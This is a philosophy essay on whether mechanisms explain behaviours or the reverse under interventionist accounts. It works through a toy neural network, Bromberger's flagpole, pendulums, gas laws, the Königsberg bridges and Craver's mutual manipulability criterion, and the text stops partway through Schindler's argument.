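# Explanatory asymmetry in interventionist accounts of mechanistic explanation

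## The question: which explains which, the mechanism or the behaviour?

Explanation is asymmetric when one thing explains another but not the reverse, even if each can be inferred from the other. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow's length does not explain the height, though a surveyor can calculate either from the other. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities whose organisation makes them jointly responsible for a behaviour. Biologists, neuroscientists and people who study artificial neural networks explain behaviours by describing mechanisms, and they take the explanation to run from the mechanism to the behaviour. Interventionism, an influential philosophical account, defines explanation by what would change if somebody manipulated something. Critics reply that manipulating either a mechanism or the behaviour it makes up changes the other, which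 would leave interventionists without the asymmetry they wanted to keep.

A network small enough to check by hand is enough to see the problem. It has one input x, which is 0 or 1, two hidden units that both copy the input, and one output:

h1 = x, h2 = x, y = 2·h1 + 0·h2

When the input x is 1, the output y is 2. "Because h1 is 1" is a decent answer to why y is 2, but "because y is 2" is a bad answer to why h1 is 1. The arithmetic doesn't favour either answer, since someone who knows the equations can work out y from h1 and h1 from y with equal certainty. The unit h2 is 1 exactly when y is 2, so it predicts the output perfectly, yet it contributes nothing to it. Philosophers call what needs explaining the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. Inference alone cannot distinguish an explanans from a mere indicator, or from the explanandum itself.

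Larger networks have the same parts. A unit's value on a given input is its activation, and a row of units that compute side by side is a layer. The multipliers 2 and 0 are weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed while the activations change with every input. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with carrying out a task; here it is the path from x through h1 to y. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that a network is a deterministic function whose activations an experimenter can read exactly and change at any point, to any precision. Experimenters cannot do this with a brain. Any remaining uncertainty about the direction of explanation in a network is therefore not due to poor instruments.

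### What an intervention settles

James Woodward, the philosopher most closely associated with interventionism, holds that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out a version of the account in which explanation requires more than this. It requires a true causal generalisation E = f(C) and the actual value of C, and the generalisation must correctly describe how E would have differed had C differed. The generalisation should also be stable, which is a matter of degree. Hooke's law gives the right force for a spring over some range of extensions but fails if the spring is stretched until it breaks. The rule for y in the small network is as stable as a rule can be. It holds even when h1 is set to 5, a value that no input produces, and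 y is then 10.

The intervention has to be ideal, meaning that it affects Y, if at all, only by way of X. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock give four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists:

- The manipulation alone fixes the value of X.
- It does not cause Y by a route that avoids X.
- Nothing that affects Y by such a route causes the manipulation.
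- Causes of Y that do not lie on the path through X keep their values.

A drug trial can fail the second condition. If taking part in the treatment makes patients feel better, giving them a drug speeds their recovery even if the drug is inert.

Setting a variable is therefore different from observing it. Suppose a fair coin decides x, so that y is 2 with probability 1/2. If somebody observes that h2 is 1, the probability rises to 1, because x is a common cause of h2 and y. If somebody sets h2 to 1, it stays at 1/2. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that an intervention has set:

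P(y = 2 | h2 = 1) = 1, but P(y = 2 | do(h2 = 1)) = 1/2

P(y = 2 | h1 = 1) = 1, and P(y = 2 | do(h1 = 1)) = 1

P(h1 = 1 | y = 2) = 1, but P(h1 = 1 | do(y = 2)) = 1/2

An observer finds the same number in all three lines and an experimenter does not. The same result appears in single runs with the input held at 1:

| Manipulation | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| set h1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
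| set h2 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| set y to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For a single output, interventionists easily get the right direction of explanation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) treats this direction as part of the account itself, since if causation runs from X to Y, intervening on Y does not change X.

Setting y to 0 means overwriting the rule that computes y while leaving the rules for h1 and h2 in place, so the experimenter relies on an order of computation that was already there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes the general point that "intervention" is a causal notion, so nobody can use it to reduce causation to something non-causal. This circularity need not be vicious, because one can check that a change to h1 was clean without first knowing whether h1 affects y. But interventions reveal a direction between causes and effects,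 and it is much less obvious that there is a direction to reveal when two things are not related as cause and effect.

### Causes before, parts within

A mechanism and its behaviour are often not cause and effect. In 1996 the philosopher Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through parts interacting under direct causal laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* counts this definition as arguably the first. The causation it describes is between the parts. Most writers take the relation between the parts and the whole to be constitution, which they regard as non-causal.

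The same behaviour can have both an etiological and a constitutive explanation. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, use the example of the kidney, which regulates the concentration of dissolved particles in blood plasma. An etiological explanation cites earlier causes, such as the kidney's development or the natural selection that shaped it. A constitutive explanation describes how the glomeruli (the kidney's filters), the loop of Henle and the other parts work together to keep ion concentrations steady. Both are good explanations. The small network also has both, if we suppose that somebody trained it. The etiological explanation of why it doubles its input is that training drove one weight to 2 and the other to 0, and the constitutive explanation is that h1 copies x and the output unit doubles h1.

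Ordinary questions tend to blur causal and constitutive explanation. Ylikoski, in *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, asks three things about a glass: how it became fragile, what makes it fragile, and why it broke. The process that made it fragile and the blow that broke it are earlier events, while its molecules and their bonds are what make it fragile. But someone who asks "Why is the glass fragile?" may want to know about either the process or the molecules, and an answer about one would be useless to someone who wanted the other.

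Siegel and Craver accept interventionism for causes and complain that its defenders have neglected constitution. As it stands, they argue, Woodward's theory explains the value of one variable by the value of another, and it is not equipped for the relation between a part and an input-output regularity of the whole. One could try to force the case into shape by treating a capacity, say completing a memory from a partial cue, as a switch that is on or off. They list what then goes wrong:

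- Engaging the capacity activates a brain region, but the region may lie downstream of the ones that do the work.
- Removing a region abolishes the capacity, but perhaps only because of swelling next to the lesion.
- Stimulating a region brings back a memory, but perhaps because activity spreads to the neighbours.

Mechanists and interventionists both regard the swelling and the spreading as faults of imprecise instruments, because a manipulation with such side effects is not ideal and an experimenter can avoid them in a network. The downstream region is harder to dismiss. Feeding the small network x = 1 engages it and sets h2 to 1 every time, although h2 has a weight of 0.

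### Three things called "behaviour"

Ylikoski also objects that writers on mechanisms use "behaviour" for both events and capacities, although the two need different kinds of explanans. In a network the word covers at least three things, and whether the mechanism explains the behaviour or the reverse depends on which one is meant.

"Behaviour" can mean a single output, here y = 2 on the input x = 1. The activation h1 = 1 and the rule for y together explain that output, and the table above shows that the explanation runs in this direction.

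The behaviour can also be a difference between outputs, such as y being 2 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0. Ylikoski advises treating whatever the two cases share as background and looking for the explanans among the things that differ. The weight of 2 is the same in both runs, so it is background. The activations of h1 and h2 both differ. In the run with x = 1, setting h1 to 0 closes the gap, whereas setting h2 to 0 leaves it at 2, so h1 explains the difference. The gap does not explain h1 in turn. The gap is not the value of any unit, so an experimenter can change it without touching the hidden units only by overwriting y in one of the runs, which leaves h1 unchanged. The direction of explanation is the same as for one output, but the explanans now depends on the contrast. If the contrast is instead between this network and one whose weight on h1 is 3, both with x = 1, the weight explains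 the difference and h1, which is the same in both, does not.

The behaviour can also mean the whole input-output function, y = 2x. No particular activation explains this function, because it covers every input. The candidate explanations are the wiring and the weights. Raising the weight on h1 from 2 to 3, for example, changes the function to 3x. We cannot run the reverse test of changing the function to see whether the parts stay as they were, because the function supervenes on the parts, which means that it cannot change without some change in them.

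Raising h2's weight from 0 to 1 also yields 3x without changing h1's weight, but this manipulation seems to fail the first condition on ideal interventions. It does not fix the function by itself, since the function still depends on h1's weight. No manipulation is even a candidate for changing the function while leaving all the parts unchanged.

The forward half of the test is also in doubt. Ylikoski notes that a system and its parts do not exist independently, so any intervention on the parts is at the same time an intervention on the system. The step from 2x to 3x takes no time and follows no causal route. The experimenter could change one of the two variables y and h1 and observe the other, but cannot do this with the function and the full set of parts because they are not separate.

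### Why a redescribed behaviour does not explain itself

The formula y = 2x is a phenomenal model, which redescribes the behaviour without describing what produces it. Siegel and Craver's stock example of an explanation that only redescribes is that a sleeping pill puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep.

Whether such a formula explains anything depends on what is being explained. Siegel and Craver imagine a woman who heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, helps to explain why the balloon popped, because it relates the heating to the expansion. It does not explain why gases expand when heated, because that is the regularity it states. Similarly, "x was 1 and the network doubles its input" is a good etiological explanation of one output, but "it doubles its input" does not explain why the network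 doubles its input, because it only restates that it does.

Millière and Buckner make a related objection to people who say that a language model merely predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) or merely multiplies matrices, and who treat this as settling what the model can do. They call this the "Re-description Fallacy". They also say that even a complete mathematical description of a large model would be useless, on its own, for explaining what the model does in a specific context. This is a different objection and should be treated separately. The complete description of the small network is three equations long and explains its doubling about as well as anything could. The problem with the corresponding description of a language model is its size, which limits what a reader can do with it.

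The sleeping pill example shows only that a behaviour does not explain itself. Ylikoski rightly distinguishes the principle that nothing constitutes itself from the asymmetry principle that a whole does not constitute its parts, because a theory could rule out self-explanation and still allow mechanism and behaviour to explain each other.

Looking inside the system is not always enough either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one that is "explanatorily faithful", meaning that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the network's activations on some body of inputs. The rule y = h1 + h2 meets their definition as worded, because it gives the small network's correct output and the correct values of h1 and h2 on both inputs. But it is wrong about which unit produces the output, and only an intervention exposes this mistake. If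 we set h2 to 0 while x is 1, the rule predicts an output of 1, but the network gives 2.

### The question, and what could answer it

Suppose a system's parts and their organisation fix its input-output function. If explanation depends on what would change in a stable way under ideal interventions, does it follow that the parts explain the function but not the reverse? Or does the direction of explanation have to come from somewhere else? Ylikoski, for example, bases it on the claim that the parts can exist without the system, while the system cannot exist without some parts.

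Test cases like the flagpole can refute a theory that gives the wrong verdict, but they do not show what makes the right verdict right. Conceptual arguments start from the theories' own definitions, above all from mutual manipulability. This is Carl Craver's criterion that a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the whole's activity and changing the whole's activity changes the part. Because the criterion is symmetric, it is unlikely to establish whether the mechanism explains the behaviour or the behaviour explains the mechanism, and several philosophers have proposed replacements.

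Neural networks add evidence that the older debate did not have. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run into another and measure the change in output. This tests the path from a unit to an output and gives only indirect evidence about the function as a whole. Using formal definitions of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm, a reader can check on paper whether the relation is symmetric. Proofs and exhaustive searches show how far a function and its inner workings determine each other. Even in these networks the function does not determine the parts, since weights of 1 and 1 would also give y = 2x.

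Training histories are the awkward case because behaviour comes first in them. The errors a network makes early in training help produce its later weights, much as what kidneys did for ancestral organisms helps explain why kidneys now have the parts they do.

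## Test cases: flagpoles, pendulums and examples without causes

Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, the leading theory of explanation in the mid-twentieth century, does not account for the direction of explanation. Under this model, an explanation of E is a sound deductive argument with E as its conclusion. Its premises state particular conditions and at least one law of nature, and every premise must be necessary to the argument. But many laws are equations, and an equation that can be solved for one quantity can usually be solved for any of the others. Each of these calculations then counts as an explanation under the model.

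### Bromberger's building and the flagpole

Sylvain Bromberger made this objection in "Why-Questions" (1966), using the Empire State Building rather than a flagpole. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2018) reproduce his example in *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry*. A ray of light from the tip of the building reaches a point on Fifth Avenue, where it makes an angle with the line to the base. Bromberger wrote that anyone who knows this angle and the distance from that point to the base can deduce the building's height, but has not explained why the building is that high. In Khalifa and colleagues' version, the angle is 60° and the distance is 839.5 feet, which gives a height of 1,454 feet.

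The pendulum example seems to be Bromberger's, since Woodward (1984), in *Explanatory Asymmetries*, traces it to Bromberger's 1966 article. The flagpole's origin is less clear. Jansson (2014), in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement*, credits it to Bromberger "with slightly different details", while Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, associates it with Hempel, who discussed it in 1965.

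The flagpole needs one formula and its inverse:

shadow = height / tan(elevation of the sun)

height = shadow × tan(elevation of the sun)

When the sun is at 30°, where the tangent is about 0.577, a 10 m pole casts a 17.3 m shadow. Someone who measures the shadow and the sun's angle can multiply 17.3 m by 0.577 to get the pole's height. The premises of this second calculation are true, the derivation needs all of them, and one is a law (light travels in straight lines), so the calculation counts as an explanation of the pole's height under Hempel's model.

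For a pendulum of length L that makes small swings, the period T, meaning the time for one full swing, also comes with an inverse:

T = 2π√(L/g)

L = g(T/2π)²

On Earth, where the acceleration due to gravity, g, is about 9.81 m/s², a 1 m pendulum has a period of about 2.0 seconds. We can also calculate the length from the period, and 2.0 seconds gives about 1 m. The length explains the period, but nobody would say that this pendulum is a metre long because it takes two seconds to swing.

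Hempel accepted the consequence. As Woodward reports his view, people find it more natural to explain effects by their causes, but this is a fact about their psychology and gives no objective reason to rank one derivation above the other.

Philip Kitcher tried to do better within the inferential approach by asking which patterns of argument a science needs. Physicists can already derive an object's dimensions from its origin and later history. A second pattern, deriving dimensions from shadows, would add to the list of patterns without yielding new conclusions, so Kitcher's account rules out explaining the flagpole's height by its shadow. Khalifa and colleagues point to a case from Eric Barnes that the account does not handle. In a closed system of particles, Newton's laws let us calculate past positions from present ones in the same way as future ones. Kitcher's criteria therefore favour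 neither calculation, yet the present state does not explain the past.

Woodward has two objections to the idea, which Barnes's case might suggest, that time order supplies the direction. First, we often judge causal direction between variables that have no clear time order, such as quarterly economic figures. Second, if explaining is just deriving, as Hempel thought, it is hard to see why it should matter which quantity took its value first, and simply adding a rule that causes come earlier doesn't explain why.

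### Which manipulations of a shadow count

Woodward's own answer to the flagpole case uses three manipulations. Shortening the pole changes the shadow, and so does replacing the sun with a light at a different angle. Putting up a barrier that keeps sunlight off the pole removes the shadow without changing the pole's height or the sun's position. So the pole's height and the sun's elevation explain the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain either of them.

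One can of course also change the shadow by sawing two metres off the pole, and then shadow and height do change together. But sawing is not an ideal intervention on the shadow with respect to the height, because it changes the height directly and not by way of the shadow. The manipulations of a pendulum's period sort in the same way:

| Manipulation | Shadow or period | Ideal intervention on the shadow or period? | Height or length afterwards |
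|---|---|---|---|
| saw 2 m off a 10 m pole, light at 45° | 10 m to 8 m | no | 8 m |
| move the light from 45° to 30° | 10 m to 17.3 m | yes | 10 m |
| block the light | 10 m to none | yes | 10 m |
| lengthen a 1 m pendulum to 2 m | 2.0 s to 2.8 s | no | 2 m |
| carry the pendulum to the Moon | 2.0 s to 4.9 s | yes | 1 m |
| drive the bob with a motor | 2.0 s to 3.0 s | yes | 1 m |

No manipulation that qualifies as an intervention on the shadow or the period changes the flagpole's height or the pendulum's length, and adding more examples to the table would not alter this. A manipulation of the shadow could change the height only through the shadow, which is impossible because shadows do not act on poles, or by some other route, which would disqualify it as an intervention.

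Woodward calls an intervention "hard" if it takes complete control of a variable, as the barrier and the motor do. Moving the light is a "soft" intervention because the shadow still depends on the pole's height but now also varies for a reason unrelated to the height. Soft interventions do not have to meet the condition that the manipulation alone fixes the variable's value.

In the small network, raising h2's weight to turn 2x into 3x failed as a hard intervention on the function, but it looks a lot like moving the light. If it counts as a soft intervention, then changing the function did not change h1's weight, so the function does not explain that weight. But it may well not count, because h2's weight is part of what makes up the function rather than a cause of its being 3x.

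### The barometer

A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, but neither explains the other, even though a law connecting the two would let us deduce the storm from the reading. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Turning the needle by hand would change the reading but not the weather, and somehow stopping the storm without changing the air pressure would not affect the reading.

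The drop in pressure also moves the needle, but it brings the storm by a separate route, so it is not an intervention on the reading. The unit h2 in the small network is related to y as the barometer reading is to the storm. The barometer case is easier than the flagpole in one respect, because an interventionist only has to break the connection between the two effects and does not have to say which comes first.

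### One gas law and two directions

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant. Woodward describes two set-ups that obey it, both placed in a heat bath. In the first, the gas is in a rigid container. In the second, it is in a cylinder under a movable piston with a weight on top, and it expands or contracts until its pressure balances the weight.

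Suppose that both start at 300 K, 100 kPa and 1 litre, and ignore the air outside:

| Change | Rigid container | Cylinder with piston |
|---|---|---|
| heat the bath to 360 K | P rises to 120 kPa, V stays at 1 litre | V rises to 1.2 litres, P stays at 100 kPa |
| use a container half the size | P rises to 200 kPa, T stays at 300 K | not applicable |
| double the weight | not applicable | P rises to 200 kPa, V falls to 0.5 litres, T stays at 300 K |

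In a rigid container, the temperature and volume of a gas explain its pressure, whereas under a movable piston, its temperature and pressure explain its volume. The same equation holds in both cases, so it cannot determine whether pressure is the explanandum or part of the explanans.

Some philosophers, including Daniel Hausman, have concluded that no single causal diagram fits such a gas. Woodward agrees, but thinks we should use two diagrams, depending on what the apparatus holds fixed. Whether a wall can move depends on the apparatus, not on who is asking. This seems right, and it removes one motive for Hempel's view, because something objective can settle the direction even when the law does not. It also means that we cannot expect an equation relating parts to a whole to show which explains the other. For that, we would need to know what can vary while other things are held fixed.

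### A tower built for its shadow

The best-known defence of the idea that the direction of explanation depends on the questioner is van Fraassen's (1980) story about a tower, in *Pragmatics of Explanation*. A visitor complains about the tower's long shadow. The owner explains that he had the tower built 175 feet high because a certain queen, had she lived, would have been 175 years old in 1930, and that the height, the straight paths of light and trigonometry determine the shadow. A housemaid later tells the visitor that the owner wanted the shadow to fall across a particular terrace at sunset, and that the tower had to be that high to do it. If she is right, the answer to "why is the tower so high?" seems to mention the shadow.

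Woodward replies in a footnote that the height is explained by the owner's intention that there be such a shadow, which is an ordinary earlier cause. We can check this with the barrier, since blocking the sun after the tower is finished removes the shadow but leaves the tower at 175 feet. If the architect had got the trigonometry wrong and the shadow had missed the terrace, the owner's wish would still explain the height, even though the intended shadow would never have existed. Training a network towards a desired output has roughly the same form.

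Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 to the theory behind the story. For van Fraassen, an explanation answers a why-question, and the question's context determines which relation the answer must bear to its topic. Kitcher and Salmon argued that unless the theory restricts which relations are allowed, any true statement can explain any other in a suitable context. Their objection is more general than the footnote's point about the intention, which applies to only one tower. Without such a restriction, the theory cannot rule out the flagpole's shadow as an explanation of its height in a context where someone wants that explanation.

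### Direction from independence

Woodward is not fully satisfied with the interventionist answer either. People knew the direction in the flagpole case long before anyone put up a barrier to test it. And because intervention is a causal notion, the answer will not help someone who finds causal direction puzzling. He therefore looks for ordinary facts about the world that tend to accompany causal direction.

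He relies on two. The first is stability. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, holds for different masses and distances. The second, which matters more in the flagpole case, is that causally independent variables are usually statistically independent too. Two variables are causally independent when neither causes the other and nothing causes both.

He derives a test for three variables from the second. Suppose we know that either X and Y cause Z or X and Z cause Y, and that there are no omitted common causes. If X and Y are statistically independent and each is correlated with Z, then X and Y cause Z.

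Three poles at three times of day are enough to try this out. The entries are shadow lengths:

| Pole | Sun at 30° | Sun at 45° | Sun at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 8.7 m | 5.0 m | 2.9 m |
| 10 m | 17.3 m | 10.0 m | 5.8 m |
| 20 m | 34.6 m | 20.0 m | 11.5 m |

Each height occurs once with each elevation, so knowing a pole's height doesn't help predict the sun's elevation. The shadow correlates with both, since it grows with the pole's height and shrinks as the sun climbs. By this test, height and elevation are therefore the causes and the shadow is the effect. If shadow and elevation caused the height instead, they should be independent of each other, but a shadow longer than 30 m occurs only with the sun at 30°.

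The rival explanation, which derives the pole's height from its shadow and the sun's elevation, also leaves a coincidence unexplained. In the row for the 10 m pole, the shadow shortens from 17.3 m to 10 m to 5.8 m as the sun climbs, but its length multiplied by the tangent of the sun's elevation stays at exactly 10 m. If shadow and elevation were separate causes of the height, their values would have to stay coordinated all day for no reason. Woodward counts such unexplained coincidences as a defect in an explanation. He can therefore reply to Hempel that getting the direction wrong makes an explanation worse by a standard that does not involve anyone's psychology.

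The test also connects with interventions. The sun's elevation affects the shadow and is independent of the pole's height, so its natural daily variation acts as a soft intervention on the shadow. If height were the effect, we would expect to find a comparable way of changing height that was independent of the shadow, but there is none among these three variables.

Both gas cases also give the right result. Across many rigid containers of different sizes and temperatures, volume and temperature are uncorrelated, and pressure correlates with each. Across many weighted pistons, temperature and pressure are uncorrelated.

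All the pendulums in one town have practically the same g, so length and period determine each other one to one, and the data fit either causal direction equally well. The test can't be applied without a third variable, such as g itself, which would vary if we compared pendulums on the Earth and the Moon. For the flagpole, Woodward describes a different third variable, the decision of whoever made the pole. That decision caused the pole's height, and it correlates with the shadow. If the shadow also caused the height, the height would have two separate causes that happened to agree.

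For the small network, the obvious three variables are the two weights and the slope of the function, which is their sum. If the two weights are drawn at random and independently, each correlates with the slope. The test then supports treating the weights as explaining the slope rather than the reverse, provided that it applies to constitution at all. Woodward states it only for causes. The test would also fail for networks trained to a slope of 2, because one weight is then always 2 minus the other, and the weights have a common cause that the three variables omit.

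Elliott and Lange (2022), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, find much to like in this as a method of discovering direction, but doubt that it shows what direction depends on. Suppose somebody blows up flagpoles over the course of a day and, by coincidence, height and the sun's elevation end up correlated among the poles we observe. We might be left with only the diagonal of the table above, where the tallest pole goes with the highest sun. Height and elevation are then no longer statistically independent, but the poles still cause the shadows and not the reverse.

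One could answer that independence concerns objective chances, not frequencies in a small, unlucky sample. Elliott and Lange then imagine a world with two kinds of particle, p-ons and q-ons, which pop into existence at two special places. The laws make the chances of a p-on and a q-on rise and fall together, although neither particle causes the other and they have no common cause. Once they exist, the particles push other particles in the ordinary way. The principle fails in this world, but the direction from push to movement seems unaffected.

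Woodward has an answer to such examples. He claims only that independence holds widely but contingently in our world, and is part of the "worldly infrastructure" that makes causal reasoning succeed. He does not claim that direction consists in independence, and he declines to discuss worlds very unlike ours.

That protects the principle but leaves it open to an objection. Elliott and Lange point out that a follower of Hempel can agree that objective statistics track our judgements of direction and still hold that the direction comes from us. They suggest that an interventionist should look for the source of the direction in whatever makes it true that intervening on the fire would change the smoke and not vice versa. This is a fair demand, and independence does not meet it. Where independence holds, it is good evidence of which way an explanation runs, but the direction of explanation in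 the flagpole case does not seem to depend on it.

### Explanations without causes

In every case solved so far, causation supplied the direction of explanation. Jansson argues that causal theories, including interventionism, generally handle asymmetry this way, and that doing so commits them to too much. Newton claimed to have explained the motions of the planets and the tides by gravity, and in the same passage said that he had not found gravity's cause. If an explanation has to describe a causal relation, anyone agnostic about the relation must also be agnostic about the explanation. Newton's position may have been mistaken, but it seems coherent.

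Other explanations don't seem to involve a cause. Khalifa and colleagues take one from the philosopher Marc Lange. At every moment, two points exactly opposite each other on the equator have the same temperature. The weather at each place explains its temperature, but not why there must always be such a pair. Explaining that takes some mathematics. Let D(x) be the temperature at x minus the temperature at the opposite point. If D is 3 degrees at one place, it is −3 degrees at the opposite place, and since temperature varies continuously along the equator, D must be 0 somewhere in between.

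This explanation is asymmetric, since the existence of the pair explains neither the continuity of temperature nor the theorem about continuous functions. Khalifa and colleagues observe that logic alone accounts for this asymmetry, because one cannot validly infer the theorem or the continuity from the existence of the pair. They develop a theory on which an explanation is an inference that succeeds where its competitors fail. But they allow that the hardest cases call for causal concepts, and logic cannot account for an asymmetry when the inferences in both directions are valid.

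Several philosophers have tried to extend interventionism to non-causal explanations by dropping the interventions and saying that X explains Y if Y would have been different had X been different. Lange (2021) argues in *Asymmetry as a challenge to counterfactual accounts of non-causal explanation* that this is not enough, since two facts can each depend on the other in this way while only one explains the other. The theory therefore needs a further condition that determines which fact explains which, and that condition has to make sense where there are no causes. Lange contends that several recent proposals, including one of Woodward's, fail to provide this.

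The flagpole shows the problem if we hold the sun fixed. *Facing asymmetry* (Jäntgen 2021) notes that if the height had been different, the shadow would have been too, and that if the shadow had been different, so would the height. Interventions remove the second dependence for the flagpole, but the bridges of Königsberg are a harder case.

In 1735 Königsberg had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and nobody had managed a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed why. A walker who passes through an area uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. So every area except the first and last must have an even number of bridges, and at most two areas can have an odd number. In Königsberg all four areas had an odd number (5, 3, 3 and 3), so the walk was impossible. Conversely, if the bridges connect all the areas and at most two areas have an odd number, a walk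 is possible. Removing any one of Königsberg's bridges would have left two odd areas and made the walk possible.

Most people would say that the odd numbers explain why the walk is impossible, not the other way round. But if either had been different, the other would have been too. There is also no equivalent here of the person with the barrier, because no one can make the walk possible while leaving four areas with odd numbers of bridges.

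Woodward's argument starts from the builders, whose decisions caused the bridges' arrangement. If the impossibility of the walk also explained the arrangement's odd numbers, those numbers would have two explanations, the decisions and the impossibility, which would correlate with each other for no stated reason. This is the same argument as the one about the maker of the flagpole, and Woodward admits he is assuming that non-causal explanations obey a similar rule.

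Elliott and Lange reply that there is no unexplained correlation. The builders' decisions caused both the odd numbers and the impossibility of the walk, so they explain the correlation whichever direction the non-causal explanation takes. And if having a causal explanation made a non-causal one redundant, Euler's explanation would be redundant too, since the builders' decisions also explain why the walk was impossible. An interventionist can hardly deny that they explain it, because different decisions would have made the walk possible.

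Lange uses a rocket to illustrate what he thinks is missing. A rocket at rest holds hot gas under pressure. When a valve on the left opens, gas escapes to the left and the rocket accelerates to the right. The causal explanation is that the gas now pushes harder on the right-hand wall than on the left, where part of the wall is gone. One might also explain the motion by conservation of momentum, since the exhaust carries momentum to the left and the rocket must therefore move to the right. As Elliott and Lange present the case, this second argument fails to explain because nothing makes the exhaust's motion prior to the rocket's, not because a causal explanation exists. For the bridges, they likewise want a consideration that makes the odd numbers prior to the impossible walk, and they do not think that facts about the builders could provide it.

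Another response keeps the interventions but drops the assumption that they reveal only causes. Jaegwon Kim supplied the standard example in the 1970s. When Socrates dies, Xanthippe becomes a widow instantly, however far away she is, and causes do not work that way. Yet knocking the cup of hemlock from Socrates' hand would have kept Xanthippe from becoming a widow. Intervening on her widowhood would not have saved Socrates. If they had divorced the day before, she would not have become a widow, but he would still have died.

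The example is persuasive, but it has the same structure as the flagpole. Widowhood depends on a marriage as well as a death, just as the shadow depends on the sun as well as the pole, so there is a second way to change each. The possibility of the walk depends only on the odd and even numbers of bridges, so there is no second way to change it and an intervention on it is impossible. An interventionist has to decide what that impossibility means. For causes, Woodward counts it in favour of asymmetry, because he takes "no intervention on Y that changes X" to cover the case in which nobody can intervene on Y at all. Applying this to the bridges would require an intervention on the odd numbers that affects the walk only through them, and he denies that there is one because the numbers and the possibility of the walk are not distinct enough.

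Jäntgen proposes a weaker notion, the quasi-intervention, which is meant to work without causes. It combines a 2018 suggestion of Woodward's with the ordinary idea of an intervention. On this theory, X explains Y if Y depends on changes in X that a quasi-intervention brings about. For mathematical relations in which many values of the explanans correspond to one value of the explanandum, Jäntgen argues that even the bare counterfactual theory gives the right direction of explanation. For those in which the values correspond one to one, the quasi-interventionist theory makes the explanation symmetric, and Jäntgen suggests accepting this.

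Euler's condition and the possibility of the walk seem to match one to one, so accepting the result means giving up a judgement that most writers on the bridges share. This is a real objection to the result, but perhaps not a decisive one, since Woodward was already suggesting in 1984 that explanation is not always asymmetric. The full layout of the bridges does not match the possibility of the walk one to one, because many different layouts rule out the walk.

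A network's weights are related to its input-output function as the layout is to the walk, since different weights can give the same function. If Jäntgen is right about such relations, and if this one counts as mathematical, then we can say that the weights explain the function, and not the reverse, without appealing to causes. The argument would not apply to a description of the mechanism so abstract that it matched the function one to one.

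## The conceptual argument: manipulation runs both ways between part and whole

In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver wrote that mechanisms produce the phenomena they explain. The phenomenon does not produce the mechanism, so explanation could take its direction from production. Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, argues that Craver could no longer explain the asymmetry this way after 2007, when he replaced production with an interventionist criterion that works the same way in both directions.

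### Craver's two conditions

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver wanted to separate the parts of a system that belong to the mechanism for an activity from the parts that merely happen to be there. His criterion, mutual manipulability, has two conditions:

- Bottom-up: if an ideal intervention sets the part's activity to some value, the whole's activity takes a corresponding value.
- Top-down: if an ideal intervention sets the whole's activity to some value, the part's activity takes a corresponding value.

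Craver's example is word-stem completion, a task in which people read a list of words and later complete the words from their beginnings. A large enough change in someone's heart rate will affect how well they do, so the heart meets the bottom-up condition. But completing word stems doesn't normally change heart rate, so the heart fails the top-down condition, and Craver concludes that it is not part of the mechanism. He uses the top-down condition to exclude background conditions, which are things a system needs to work but that the task does not affect.

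The bottom-up condition excludes parts that respond to changes in the whole without contributing to its behavior. For example, blood flow in the brain rises during cognitive tasks, but Craver says preventing the rise would not stop anyone from performing them.

In Craver's most explicit statement of the criterion, meeting both conditions is enough to show relevance, and failing both is enough to show irrelevance. Read literally, this leaves the heart and the blood flow undecided, because each meets one condition and fails the other. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that he must nevertheless require both, since in practice he rules out parts that fail only one.

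We can apply both conditions to the small network if we treat switching the input x from 0 to 1 as the way to engage the whole:

| Part | Bottom-up: change the part while x is 1 | Top-down: switch x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | setting it to 0 takes y from 2 to 0 | changes from 0 to 1 |
| h2 | setting it to 0 leaves y at 2 | changes from 0 to 1 |
| weight on h1 | raising it to 3 takes y from 2 to 3 | stays at 2 |
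| weight on h2 | raising it to 1 takes y from 2 to 3 | stays at 0 |

Only h1 meets both conditions. The unit h2 is like the blood flow, and the two weights are like the heart. This result makes sense if the behaviour is a single output, but not if it is the whole function y = 2x, because the weights are then the best candidates for explaining it.

But switching the input engages the network without changing its function, which is 2x before and after. Baumgartner and Casini make the same distinction for the worm *C. elegans*. Tapping the worm on the head manipulates the input to its locomotion. Manipulating the locomotion itself, understood as a relation between inputs and outputs, would require something like rewiring the worm's brain. "Manipulating the whole" can mean either of these two experiments, and the argument about symmetry depends on which one we mean.

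### Schindler's argument

Craver accepts that his criterion is symmetric. Most causal relations run one way, he writes, but "all constitutive dependency relationships are bidirectional", and he gives this as a reason not to regard constitution as causation. Schindler's argument starts from this admission:

1. A mechanism explains a phenomenon because of the constitutive relation between them.
2. Craver spells out this relation as mutual manipulability.
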